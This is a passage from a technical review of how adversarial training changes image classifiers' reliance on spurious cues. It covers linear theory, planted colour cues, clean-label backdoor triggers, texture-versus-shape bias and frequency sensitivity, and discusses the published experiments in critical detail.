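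Limited data can reverse the effects of adversarial training. Javanmard and colleagues found that ℓ2 adversarial training reduces a linear model's error on unattacked data when the model has more parameters than training examples, but increases it when there are enough examples. Ribeiro and colleagues showed that with more parameters than examples, every attack budget below a certain threshold produces the same solution, the smallest weights that fit the training data perfectly. For ℓ2 attacks, ordinary gradient descent starting from zero reaches this solution too, so a small ℓ2 budget would not change reliance on spurious features. Image networks have far more parameters than training images, but they are not linear, so it is unclear whether this applies to them.

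Because the regression model assumes unlimited data, standard training finds the true weights, which are zero for spurious features. Adversarial training can then only raise the spurious share or leave it at zero, so the model cannot explain the Wide ResNets that seemed to rely less on backgrounds after ℓ∞ training. Explaining them requires a model in which standard training already relies on the spurious feature, as it does in real image classifiers.

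### A classification model with noisy core features

The classification model that Wang and colleagues analyse has this property. Its treatment of unperturbed data comes from *On the Effect of Key Factors in Spurious Correlation* (Wang and Wang, 2024). The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each example has a core attribute that always equals y and a spurious attribute that equals y with probability ζ. For Waterbirds, ζ would be 0.95.

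The classifier does not see these attributes directly. It sees a noisy feature for each one, drawn from a Gaussian distribution centred on μ when the attribute is +1 and on −μ when it is −1. (This kind of data is called a Gaussian mixture, because each feature comes from one of two overlapping clusters.) Wang and colleagues define the separability of a feature as

m = μᵀΣ⁻¹μ

where Σ is now the covariance of that feature around its centre. A larger m means that the clusters overlap less and the attribute is easier to recognise. They write m₁ for the core feature and m₂ for the spurious one. If a feature is a single number with variance 1, then m = μ². A classifier that uses only this feature identifies the attribute correctly 84% of the time when m = 1 and 98% of the time when m = 4.

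The noise makes the spurious feature useful to standard training. A core feature with m₁ = 1 gives the wrong answer 16% of the time, so adding a second feature that usually agrees with the label improves accuracy. In the regression model, by contrast, the spurious feature cannot improve a prediction that already uses the core features correctly.

For features that are single numbers with variance 1, take a linear classifier that gives the core feature a weight of 1 and the spurious feature a weight of v. Its accuracy is

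- Φ((μ₁ + vμ₂) / √(1 + v²)) on the majority group, where the spurious attribute matches the label
- Φ((μ₁ − vμ₂) / √(1 + v²)) on the minority group, where it does not

Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The classifier with the highest training accuracy has v = τμ₂/μ₁, where τ solves

τ = tanh(½ ln(ζ/(1 − ζ)) − m₁m₂τ/(m₁ + τ²m₂))

Both sides of the equation contain τ, so it has to be solved numerically. When ζ = 0.5, the spurious attribute is uninformative and τ is zero. As ζ approaches 1, τ also approaches 1.

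With m₁ = m₂ = 1 and ζ = 0.95, τ is about 0.76, and a classifier from standard training is right on 92% of majority examples and 58% of minority examples. Its accuracy is 90% on the training distribution but 75% on data with equal numbers from each group. A classifier that used only the core feature would score 84% on both, which is about six points lower on the training distribution and nine points higher on the balanced data.

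### The two-stage proxy

Adversarial training generates new perturbations after every update, which makes it difficult to analyse mathematically. Wang and colleagues replace it with a simpler procedure:

1. Find the best linear classifier for the unperturbed training data.
2. Shift every training example by the budget ε in the direction that most reduces this classifier's confidence in the correct label.
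3. Find the best linear classifier for the perturbed data.
4. Compare the two classifiers' accuracy on unperturbed, balanced test data.

The perturbations in this procedure never adapt to the second classifier. This matters less for a linear classifier under ℓ∞ attack, because the worst perturbation depends only on the sign of each weight and so stays the same during training unless a weight changes sign. Under ℓ2, the worst perturbation also depends on the relative size of the weights, so it changes gradually as they do. In a deep network it can change in much more complicated ways, and the procedure may be a poor approximation.

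The procedure can also fail when the spurious correlation is very weak. Every perturbation shifts the features towards the wrong label, which leaves information about the correct label in the perturbed data. The second classifier can use this information by giving the spurious feature a negative weight. Real adversarial training would prevent that, because the attack would reverse direction as soon as the weight changed sign.

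### When perturbations reduce reliance

Wang and colleagues find that ℓ∞ perturbations can improve accuracy on balanced data when the spurious correlation is moderate, or when it is strong but the core feature is easier to separate than the spurious one. If the correlation is strong and the spurious feature is easier to separate, both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ perturbations can reduce accuracy.

The examples below are my illustrations, not results from the paper. They apply its two-stage procedure to single-number features with variance 1. The ℓ∞ budget is 0.1 and the ℓ2 budget is 0.14, following the paper's rule of multiplying the ℓ∞ budget by the square root of the number of dimensions.

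| Core separability m₁ | Spurious separability m₂ | ζ | Balanced accuracy, standard | After ℓ∞ perturbation | After ℓ2 perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.70 | 83.1% | 83.4% | 82.9% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.95 | 74.8% | 74.6% | 74.2% |
| 4 | 1 | 0.95 | 96.4% | 96.5% | 96.3% |
| 1 | 4 | 0.95 | 63.0% | 57.9% | 57.8% |

The pattern matches what Wang and colleagues describe, but the effects differ greatly in size. The two improvements are 0.3 and 0.1 points, while a highly separable spurious feature causes a drop of about five points under either norm. When both separabilities are 1, small ℓ∞ perturbations help if ζ is below about 0.89 and do harm if it is higher.

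The improvements come from the minority group. An ℓ∞ perturbation of 0.1 shifts every feature by 0.1 towards the wrong label. This makes the spurious feature slightly less helpful in majority examples and more misleading in minority examples, where it already points to the wrong label. With μ₂ = 1 and ζ = 0.7, the spurious feature's average value in the direction of the correct label falls from 0.4 to 0.3, a loss of 25%, while the core feature's average falls from 1 to 0.9, a loss of 10%. The second classifier therefore relies less on the spurious feature.

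With ζ = 0.95, the spurious feature's average falls from 0.9 to 0.8, or about 11%. This drop is barely larger than the core feature's, and the benefit disappears. These averages are only a rough guide, because the best classifier also depends on how the two groups overlap.

An ℓ2 perturbation changes each feature in proportion to the weight the standard classifier gives it, so when that classifier relies mostly on the core feature, the perturbation changes the core feature most. At ζ = 0.7, the core feature's average falls by about 14% and the spurious feature's by about 7%, so the second classifier relies more on the spurious feature. For single-number features with equal variance, one can show that a small ℓ2 perturbation always has this effect, whatever their separabilities, as long as the standard classifier gives the spurious feature some positive weight.

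Treating the attack as a penalty on the weights helps connect the regression and classification models. Ribeiro and colleagues show that in linear classification, an attack reduces the margin of every example by ε‖θ‖_q, where the margin is how far the example lies on the correct side of the boundary. Under ℓ∞, this again discourages a large sum of absolute weights and tends to set small weights to zero. The spurious weight starts at zero in the regression model, so there is nothing to remove, but it starts above zero in the classification model, where the penalty reduces it if it is small enough.

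### Separability and scale

Wang and colleagues tested their predictions only on synthetic data, with one core and one spurious feature. They explain that researchers can control the strength of a spurious correlation in real images, but that separability is hard to measure or adjust. Their simulations of the two-stage procedure broadly matched the calculations. Ordinary adversarial training, with new perturbations at every step, gave similar results. In the two-stage simulations, ℓ2 perturbations appeared to improve accuracy in a few scattered settings, which Wang and colleagues attribute to noise. That is plausible, because in the simplest version of their model, small ℓ2 perturbations can only increase reliance on the spurious feature.

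Their theoretical maps of accuracy changes use a budget of 0.01, a hundredth of a feature's standard deviation. At that budget, the improvement in the example with ζ = 0.7 would be only about 0.03 percentage points. The analysis is therefore better evidence about the direction of the effect than about its practical importance. (The paper's main formula for accuracy after perturbation also contains a misprint. It does not reduce to the standard formula when the budget is zero, and it can give accuracies above 100%. The more general formula in the appendix gives sensible results.)

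Some of the effect that Wang and colleagues attribute to separability could come from scale. Multiplying a feature by 3 leaves its separability unchanged, because the distance between the clusters and the spread within them both triple, but it makes the feature three times as hard to disrupt with an ℓ∞ attack. In their calculations, they set the variance of every feature to 1, so whenever they made a feature more separable, they also moved its clusters further apart relative to the attack budget.

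Scale can vary independently of separability in the example with both separabilities at 1 and ζ = 0.7. At equal scales, a small ℓ∞ perturbation reduces reliance on the spurious feature. If the scale of the spurious feature is more than about 2.3 times that of the core feature, the same perturbation increases reliance, even though neither feature has become easier to recognise. A counterpart of the regression model's scale condition therefore determines whether ℓ∞ perturbations reduce or increase reliance in classification.

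Both theories fit the finding that ℓ2 training increases reliance on backgrounds more consistently than ℓ∞ training does. Only the classification model also allows ℓ∞ training to reduce reliance. But neither group measured the scale or separability of backgrounds in real photographs, so the theories cannot predict which image datasets should show an increase. Researchers can more easily study a cue they add to images, because they can choose its size and how often it matches the label.

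## Experiments that plant a spurious cue in the training data

Researchers who plant an artificial cue in the training images know its size, its complexity and how well it predicts the label. They can remove the cue from the test images, or attach it to objects of the wrong class, and compare models that differ only in how they were trained. In most of these experiments, adversarial training made models rely more on cues that the training perturbations were too weak to disrupt, and less on cues that the perturbations could disrupt.

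Removing a cue from images and adding it to images of the wrong class can give different estimates of how much a network relies on it. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) adds a patch to a growing share of the dog images in CIFAR-10 and uses standard training. As the share grew, networks soon began to mistake ships with the patch for dogs, but they still recognised dogs without the patch until nearly all the training dogs had one. These networks had learned to use both the patch and the dog's own features, so a test that only removed the patch would have missed much of their reliance on it.

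### A colour cue that raises accuracy under attack

Moayeri and colleagues planted a colour cue in CIFAR-10. In most images from five of the ten classes, they raised every value in the red channel by 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1. In most images from the other five classes, they raised the green channel instead. They swapped the two colours in the remaining images. The ratio of majority to minority images ranged from 1:1, where colour is unrelated to the class, to 19:1, where it matches the class group 95% of the time.

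They trained a ResNet-18 on each version and attacked it on test images with the same correlation as its training images. Models trained with a stronger correlation were more accurate, and the advantage was larger under attack. The accuracy gap between the strongest and weakest correlations was up to four times as large on attacked images as on unattacked ones. A brightness cue, which multiplied all pixel values by 1.25 or 0.75, also raised accuracy under attack.

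A spurious correlation can therefore make a model more robust to attack if the correlation still holds in the test images. But all these models had standard training, so the experiment does not show that adversarial training makes a model rely more on colour. It does show why that might happen, because adversarial training minimises a model's loss under attack and the colour cue helps keep that loss low. The researchers did not report accuracy with the colours removed or reversed, where a model that relied on them would do worse.

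Each colour goes with five classes, so the cue gives only partial information. At a ratio of 19:1, a model that used only colour would be right about 19% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing. Colour can help a model under attack tell a cat from a dog, which are in different groups, but not a cat from a deer, which are in the same group.

Moayeri and colleagues also tried a more realistic cue, the backgrounds in ImageNet-9, and this time included their robust networks. They fine-tuned each network once on Mixed-Same images, where the background matches the class, and once on Mixed-Rand images. They then tested each version on the same kind of images, with and without an attack that used the norm and budget from the network's original training. Matching backgrounds raised accuracy for every network, and the gain was nearly always larger under attack.

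Some of that difference may arise because accuracy under attack has more room to improve. A network that classifies 95% of unattacked images correctly can gain at most five percentage points. The experiment also compares two sets of images, not two training methods. Still, it suggests that robust networks can use backgrounds to resist attacks, as one would expect from the colour experiment.

### The size of the cue and the attack budget

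The colour cue is useful under attack because it is much larger than the perturbations that attackers usually make. A shift of 0.25 is about eight times an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. For ℓ2, the shift changes all 1,024 values in one channel of a 32 by 32 image, so its size is 0.25 × √1,024 = 8, or 16 times a common budget of 0.5. (Values cannot exceed 1, so the shift is somewhat smaller in bright images.)

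An attacker can make a reddened image equally consistent with either colour without removing the whole shift, by lowering the red channel by 0.125 and raising the green channel by 0.125. This still takes four times the ℓ∞ budget, or about eleven times the ℓ2 budget. Within those budgets, an ℓ∞ attack can reduce the added difference between red and green from 0.25 to about 0.19, and an ℓ2 attack only to about 0.23.

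The brightness cue is similar for medium-grey pixels, whose values change from 0.5 to 0.625 or 0.375. It is weaker in dark areas, where multiplying a small value by 1.25 hardly changes it.

These calculations describe the cue in the image, so they show only that a network could use colour robustly. A network may respond to colour in a way that is easier to disrupt. The calculations also resemble the scale condition in the regression theory, under which ℓ∞ training favours spurious features that vary over a large range.

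### Stickers, watermarks and single pixels

Most experiments that combine planted cues with adversarial training come from research on backdoor attacks. In a backdoor attack, an attacker adds a pattern called a trigger to some of the training images so that the model associates it with a target class. In the clean-label version, these images already belong to the target class, so the trigger is an ordinary spurious feature. Researchers then add the trigger to test images from other classes and record how often the model predicts the target class. This success rate measures how often the cue overrides the object.

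Weng, Lee and Wu (2020), in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, compared standard training with ℓ∞ adversarial training. The budget was 0.3 for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 8/255 for the two sets of photographs. All the success rates below are for clean-label triggers:

| Trigger | Images | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sticker, 3 by 3 pixels | MNIST | 17.2% | 67.2% |
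| Sticker, 3 by 3 pixels | CIFAR-10 | 64.1% | 99.9% |
| Sticker, 21 by 21 pixels | ImageNet | 3.9% | 65.4% |
| Single pixel | MNIST | 12.2% | 57.0% |
| Single pixel | CIFAR-10 | 31.1% | 69.8% |
| Watermark | CIFAR-10 | 84.2% | 90.9% |
| Watermark | ImageNet | 13.4% | 46.8% |
| Blue channel set to zero in a small region | CIFAR-10 | 33.5% | 72.4% |
| Blue channel set to zero in a small region | ImageNet | 1.1% | 16.4% |

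Adversarial training increased reliance on the trigger in every case, and also when the researchers put the sticker in a random corner of each image or lowered the poisoning rate from 5% to 1%. At the 1% poisoning rate, adversarial training raised the success rate on CIFAR-10 from 15.2% to 88.9%.

Lower clean accuracy cannot easily explain these results, although it complicates comparisons of background gaps. The robust CIFAR-10 network was about 11 points less accurate on ordinary images, but a generally less accurate network would spread its mistakes over many classes, whereas the trigger sent almost every image to the same class.

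The increase does not seem specific to training on attacked images. Weng and colleagues also tested interval bound propagation, which trains a network to minimize a calculated upper limit on its worst-case loss. On CIFAR-10, with a poisoning rate of 0.5%, it raised the success rate from 81.8% to 100%. However, a network can rely heavily on a trigger without being robust. Adding denoising layers to a standard CIFAR-10 network raised the success rate from 64.1% to 99.6%, while its accuracy under attack stayed at zero.

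A trigger can cover a tiny area and still be large relative to the attack budget. Changing a pixel from black to white changes each of its three colour values by 1, about 32 times a budget of 8/255. The change has an ℓ2 norm of √3, or about 1.7, more than three times a budget of 0.5. Weng and colleagues argue that such triggers act as robust features, which adversarially trained networks favour. A NeurIPS meta-review (2020) called this a better description of the finding than a general trade-off between two kinds of robustness. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) summarises several later experiments more cautiously, saying that robustness to certain attacks may make models more vulnerable to backdoors.

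Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022) directly compared a faint cue with a strong one in *One-Pixel Shortcut*. For the strong cue, they chose one position and one extreme colour for each CIFAR-10 class, and changed that pixel in every training image of the class. The faint cue was error-minimising noise, a pattern that covers the whole image and stays within an ℓ∞ limit. An algorithm designs the noise to make the training images very easy to classify. Both cues predict the label in the training data, but neither appears in the test images.

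With standard training, a ResNet-18 reached 94.0% test accuracy when the training data had no planted cue, 19.6% when it contained the noise and 15.6% when it contained the single pixel. Adversarial training raised the accuracy with the noise to 83.0%, so the model relied on that cue much less. When the training data contained both cues, adversarial training gave an accuracy of 10.6%, about the same as guessing. The pixel is almost certainly responsible, since adversarial training largely overcomes the noise when the noise appears alone.

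Faint cues can be easy to learn. *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts* (2021) finds that standard training is very vulnerable to imperceptible patterns that a linear classifier can separate. Adversarial training makes faint patterns unreliable but leaves a single bright pixel reliable. The single-pixel experiment is an extreme case because the cue appears in every training image and always matches the label, so a network can fit all the training labels without learning anything about the objects.

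### When adversarial training removes the cue

Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022) repeated the sticker experiment with a wider range of budgets in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*. They planted a 3 by 3 checkerboard trigger in CIFAR-10 and trained networks against ℓ∞ attacks with budgets from 4/255 to 16/255. Reliance on the trigger rose with the budget up to 12/255, where the trigger worked every time. At 16/255 it almost never worked, but clean accuracy had fallen to about 70%.

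The size of the cue does not explain this reversal, because 16/255 is only about a sixteenth of the difference between black and white. The reversal may occur because attacks can imitate a cue as well as weaken it. During training, an attacker could add a faint checkerboard to images of other classes, which would train the network not to rely on the pattern. A larger budget would allow a more convincing imitation. Gao and colleagues did not test this, and the reversal could also be a side effect of the general difficulty of training with large budgets.

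They had more success with spatial adversarial training, in which the attacker moves pixels slightly instead of changing their values. They also tried a picture of Hello Kitty blended faintly into the whole image, and compared adversarial perturbations with random ones:

| Trigger and training method | Clean accuracy | Trigger success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard, standard training | 94.8% | 100% |
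| Checkerboard, random spatial changes | 83.7% | 45.0% |
| Checkerboard, spatial adversarial training | 84.2% | 3.0% |
| Blended picture, standard training | 94.5% | 98.5% |
| Blended picture, random noise | 86.9% | 56.9% |
| Blended picture, ℓ∞ training at 4/255 | 87.2% | 4.6% |

Adversarial perturbations reduced reliance on the planted cue far more than random ones that lowered clean accuracy by about the same amount. The type of perturbation also had to suit the cue, since spatial training did not work well against the blended picture. Moving pixels can distort a small checkerboard, but a picture spread over the whole image probably remains recognisable. The later journal version of the paper also concludes that common perturbations work only against certain triggers.

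Wrong labels may account for part of the improvement with the blended picture. The researchers took the poisoned images from other classes and relabelled them as the target class, so the object contradicted the label. A robust network might ignore the blended picture partly because the object is strong evidence against the label. Natural spurious correlations don't involve wrong labels.

*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021) reports a similar drop. With 5% of the training set corrupted, the backdoor trigger worked every time after standard training and never after adversarial training. As the share of corrupted images grew, the robust networks' error on the training set rose from 2% to 33%, while their error on clean test images stayed at 6% or lower. The networks apparently failed to fit the corrupted images, as expected if those images' labels contradicted the objects in them.

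But adversarial training can also stop a model from relying on a cue planted in correctly labelled images. Gao and colleagues trained with both spatial perturbations and a small ℓ∞ budget of 2/255 against a clean-label trigger in the four corners of the image. The trigger's success rate fell from 88.6% to 0.2%, and clean accuracy fell from 94.5% to 82.2%. A model can therefore become robust without relying more on a cue, even if the cue always agrees with the label.

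### Simple features and complex ones

A planted cue such as a coloured pixel is usually much simpler than the object. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) studied whether simplicity alone makes networks prefer a feature. They counted a feature as simpler if a decision boundary needs fewer linear pieces to classify as accurately as the feature allows. The boundary needs only one piece, a single threshold, if high values mean one class and low values the other, but four if the classes alternate in five bands.

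The researchers built datasets in which one simple feature and many complex ones each predicted the label perfectly. To find out which features a network used, they shuffled one kind among the examples so that it no longer matched the label. Shuffling the simple feature reduced accuracy to 50%, the same as random guessing between two classes, while shuffling all the complex ones had no effect. Networks relied on the simple feature instead of the complex ones even when it allowed only 95% accuracy and they allowed 100%.

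They found the same preference in joined images of digits and vehicles, like those Kirichenko and colleagues used. The digit always matched the vehicle. Standard networks used only the digit, although one of them reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the vehicles alone.

Adversarial training did not change this. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, accuracy under attack rose from about zero to between 98% and 99% for three networks, but all three still relied entirely on the digit. (The published table attributes accuracies of about 50% to shuffling the vehicles. This appears to be a labelling error, because the text says that shuffling the vehicles had no effect.)

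The chosen budget favored reliance on the digit over the vehicle. A perturbation of 0.3 leaves a white digit easy to distinguish from its black background, but it is almost ten times the usual ℓ∞ budget for CIFAR-10 photographs. The attack could therefore badly disrupt the complex feature (the vehicle) while hardly affecting the simple one (the digit). A fairer test would make the simple feature more fragile than the complex one.

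Shah and colleagues trained networks on synthetic data with ten simple features that were easy to perturb and ten complex ones that were harder to perturb. A classifier that used only the simple features could withstand ℓ2 perturbations of up to 0.30, and one that used all twenty could withstand up to 0.62. After adversarial training against perturbations of 0.25 or less, wide networks classified every example correctly under attack but used only the simple features. At 0.30 and above, where they would have needed the complex features too, training failed and accuracy was 50%. Adversarial training made the networks combine several simple features, but it never made them use the complex ones.

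*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) finds that bias towards shortcut features is stronger in nonlinear models than in linear ones and grows with a network's depth. Linear theories of adversarial training leave out most of this bias, so a deep network might keep using a simple cue under attack budgets at which a linear model would abandon it.

### Coloured digits

Coloured digits seem ideal for testing perturbation budgets above and below the size of a cue. *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space* (2022) tints handwritten digits red or green according to their class in 90% of the training images but only half of the test images, but it does not use adversarial training. Xin and colleagues trained adversarially on coloured digits and found almost no change in accuracy when the correlation between colour and label shifted. They did not report how this result depends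 on the size of the tint relative to the budget.

Some studies of shortcuts use "adversarial training" for a different method. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) explains that it usually means training a network's features so that a second classifier cannot detect the shortcut from them. This method targets a known cue and does not perturb images to increase the main classifier's loss, so its successes are weak evidence about robust models.

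A strong tint would make a poor test because an attack large enough to remove it would also remove the digit. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn every pixel medium grey. An attack could remove a fainter tint and leave the digit readable. If the red and green channels differed by 0.1, a budget of 0.02 would be too small to hide the colour, but a budget of 0.1 could reverse it. If cue size matters, as the other experiments suggest, reliance on the tint should rise at the smaller budget and fall at the larger one. No published experiment appears to have tested this prediction.

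## Texture, shape and image frequency in robust models

Texture is the best-known natural cue that small perturbations can erase. Standard ImageNet networks often recognise animals by fur or skin instead of by outline, and adversarial training shifts them strongly towards outlines. This shift is the main evidence that robust models stop relying on cues that people would not use. But texture is often a property of the object itself, so relying on it less is not the same as relying less on spurious cues.

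### When texture is a spurious cue

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) defines texture as an image region whose statistics stay the same from place to place. It defines shape as the contours that describe an object's three-dimensional form. An elephant's skin, a lawn and a wall of bottles all count as textures, even though each bottle has a shape.

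Both textures and shapes can be core or spurious features. The texture of an elephant's skin is core, while that of the lawn behind a dog is spurious. Similarly, a hummingbird's outline is core, while the outline of the feeder next to it is spurious.

For some classes, texture is the best evidence available. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had people pick out ImageNet classes dominated by texture, including strawberries and brain coral. A model that ignored texture would do badly on these classes.

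Critics usually object that texture is fragile. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) point out in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* that weather and digital artefacts easily distort it. People also rely on texture much less than networks do, so a texture bias makes a network less human-like whether or not the texture is spurious.

### The cue-conflict test

Geirhos and colleagues tested whether shape or texture determines how an image is classified when the two conflict. They took 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds and 48 photographs of textures, from 16 classes such as cat, clock and truck. A style-transfer algorithm redrew each object with the texture of another class, producing 1,280 images, including one of a cat with elephant skin. They used only source photographs that four standard networks had all classified correctly.

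When an image combines a cat's shape with an elephant's texture, the answer "cat" counts as a shape decision and "elephant" as a texture decision. Shape bias is the proportion of shape decisions among these two kinds of answer, excluding all others. It was 95.9% for people and 22.1% for a standard ResNet-50.

The same architecture can also learn to rely mainly on shape. The researchers trained another ResNet-50 on Stylized-ImageNet, a version of ImageNet in which each photograph has the texture of a randomly chosen painting. This network's shape bias was 81%, but its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs was 60.2%, compared with 76.1% for the standard network.

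### Shape bias after adversarial training

Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*, ran the cue-conflict test on three architectures, each with standard training and with adversarial training at an ℓ2 budget of 3. They also tested images with either shape or texture removed. To remove shape, they cut each photograph into a grid and shuffled the pieces. To remove texture, they restyled the photographs, converted them to pure black and white, or reduced the object to a silhouette. For these tests, they used only photographs that both the standard and the robust network had classified correctly before they were altered.

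| Test | AlexNet, standard / robust | GoogLeNet, standard / robust | ResNet-50, standard / robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape bias on cue-conflict images | 26.4% / 65.3% | 25.1% / 65.6% | 22.2% / 70.4% |
| Accuracy, shuffled pieces | 34.6% / 16.9% | 49.7% / 31.2% | 58.0% / 34.5% |
| Accuracy, restyled | 6.3% / 9.1% | 13.7% / 12.5% | 10.7% / 15.6% |
| Accuracy, black and white | 20.1% / 35.3% | 43.5% / 44.6% | 17.0% / 53.9% |
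| Accuracy, silhouettes | 7.7% / 9.3% | 10.2% / 24.1% | 4.0% / 22.3% |

Adversarial training roughly tripled the ResNet-50's shape bias. The robust networks lost much more accuracy than the standard networks when shape was removed, and usually did better when texture was removed. The paper describes the second result as consistent, but the robust GoogLeNet did slightly worse on restyled photographs. Most accuracies without texture are still low, so the robust networks are far from recognising shapes as people do.

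An earlier study has the better control for clean accuracy. Zhang and Zhu (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained ResNet-18s on two smaller photograph collections, Caltech-256 and Tiny ImageNet. Alongside the robust networks they trained an "underfit" one, which saw only ordinary images but was about as inaccurate as the robust networks. They then measured accuracy on restyled versions of the images that each network had originally classified correctly:

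| Training | Caltech-256, clean | Caltech-256, restyled | Tiny ImageNet, clean | Tiny ImageNet, restyled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 83.3% | 16.8% | 72.0% | 7.3% |
| Underfit | 69.0% | 9.8% | 60.4% | 7.2% |
| ℓ∞, smallest budget | 79.1% | 22.1% | 69.4% | 18.3% |
| ℓ∞, largest budget | 66.4% | 19.8% | 54.4% | 18.8% |
| ℓ2, smallest budget | 74.1% | 22.5% | 64.2% | 21.1% |
| ℓ2, largest budget | 65.2% | 20.1% | 53.4% | 19.3% |

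The underfit network did no better than the standard one on restyled images, so low clean accuracy cannot explain the robust networks' advantage. Few of the background studies include such a comparison.

Background gaps tended to grow with the perturbation budget, but here the smallest budgets already gave nearly the whole benefit, and the two norms did about equally well. A robust model trained with a small budget might therefore lose much of its texture bias without relying much more on backgrounds. Nobody seems to have tested this by measuring both in the same models.

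Adversarial training is one way to reduce texture bias. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) reports that training on images with distorted colours, noise or blur also reduces it, and that random cropping, a routine step in training, increases it.

### Problems with the shape score

The cue-conflict test has drawn much criticism, partly because the borrowed texture in the original images covers the background as well as the object. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) masked the background in white, then gradually restored the texture, and the texture bias of a standard ResNet-50 rose in proportion. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) also found that masking the background raises shape bias. The score therefore depends partly on how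 much of the image the texture fills.

Many of the images are also hard to interpret. Kim and colleagues asked 88 people to identify the shape or the texture in a sample of them, and measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.73 for shapes and 0.29 for textures.

Shape bias is also hard to interpret because it is a ratio. As Kim and colleagues note, a model that identifies 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures gets the same score as one that identifies 80% and 20%. A rising score might only mean that a model has become worse at identifying textures.

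Restricting the answers to 16 classes can also make a model look better than it is. With all 1,000 ImageNet classes allowed, standard convolutional networks identified the shape in 4% of cue-conflict images and the texture in 21%. The method of converting 1,000 classes into 16 may also affect the measured shape bias. The standard AlexNet has a shape bias of 42.9% in the original study and 26.4% in the one by Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen, who averaged the probabilities within each broad class.

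To avoid these problems, Kim and colleagues built a new test, REFINED-BIAS, from 6,000 images in 20 classes, half of them dominated by shape and half by texture. It shows one cue at a time and scores each by how high the correct class ranks among all classes. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025), which suppresses cues instead of making them compete, disputes the original finding altogether.

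These criticisms cast more doubt on the exact percentages than on the comparison between robust and standard networks. The robust ResNet-50 recognises over five times as many silhouettes as the standard one, which would not happen if it had only become worse at textures. Its accuracy on shuffled images also fell by more than 20 points. So it probably became both better at shapes and worse at textures.

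### Which frequencies robust models use

Texture and shape are hard to separate, but frequency has an exact definition. A Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of wave patterns. Low-frequency waves change slowly across the image and carry broad areas of light, dark and colour, while high-frequency waves carry fine detail. Either can be used to predict the class. Yin and colleagues trained and tested networks on filtered ImageNet photographs and got over 30% accuracy from low frequencies alone, which looked like blobs of colour, and 50% from high frequencies alone, which people can hardly see.

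Researchers tested which frequencies a network depends on by adding one wave pattern at a time to CIFAR-10 images, always with an ℓ2 norm of 4, and recording the error rate. A standard network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. An adversarially trained network was much more resistant at high frequencies but less resistant at the lowest. With random noise confined to the very lowest frequencies, the standard network made less than half as many errors as the adversarially trained one.

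The same trade-off appears with realistic corruptions. Noise and many kinds of blur mostly affect fine detail, while fog and reduced contrast mostly affect broad patterns of light and dark. The figures below are accuracies on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, averaged over five levels of severity:

| Images | Standard | Trained with random noise | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 96.3% | 93.7% | 87.3% |
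| Shot noise | 67.7% | 92.3% | 82.8% |
| Glass blur | 56.8% | 80.5% | 80.2% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 71.9% | 72.6% |
| Reduced contrast | 82.3% | 57.0% | 77.0% |

Fog is the clearest case, lowering the standard network's accuracy by about 6 points relative to unmodified images and the robust network's by about 15. The evidence on contrast is less clear. Yin and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which adversarial training lowered accuracy under the most severe contrast change from 85.7% to 55.3%. But in their own results, reduced contrast lowered the robust network's accuracy by about 10 points and the standard network's by 14. Only the network trained with random noise did clearly worse.

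Another of their experiments shows that frequency does not explain everything. A network trained on random noise with the same mix of frequencies as fog became more resistant to low-frequency waves but less accurate on foggy images, falling from 74.3% to 46.3% in the heaviest fog. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, add that the frequencies a network responds to depend on the dataset and architecture as well as the training method, so the pattern on CIFAR-10 might not hold for other datasets or architectures.

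The shift to low frequencies could either reduce or increase reliance on spurious cues. It should weaken the influence of finely detailed cues but not of broad areas of colour, such as a blue lake or a green lawn. A bird's silhouette also survives at low frequencies, so a frequency measurement cannot show whether a network is responding to the silhouette or to the sky around it.

### Comparisons with human vision

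Adversarial training makes networks more like people in their use of shape, but seems to make them less like people in the image frequencies they use. To find which frequencies people use, researchers add noise to one band of frequencies at a time and record where it disrupts recognition. *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness* (2023) applied this method to networks. People recognise ImageNet objects through a channel one octave wide, meaning that its highest frequency is twice its lowest. Networks use a wider channel, so noise that would not affect a person can disrupt them. Adversarial training seems to widen the channel further, according to *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2024).

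*Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (2026) reports an experiment that directly changed which frequencies networks rely on. Networks trained to match brain activity resist attacks better than ordinary networks and rely more on both the human channel and very low frequencies. The researchers trained other networks to favour these frequencies without any brain data. Favouring very low frequencies, below 3.5 cycles per image, modestly improved resistance to attack, but favouring the human channel, alone or together with very low frequencies, reduced it. Robustness thus appears to be separate from reliance on the human channel.

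### Simpler filters and more sky detectors

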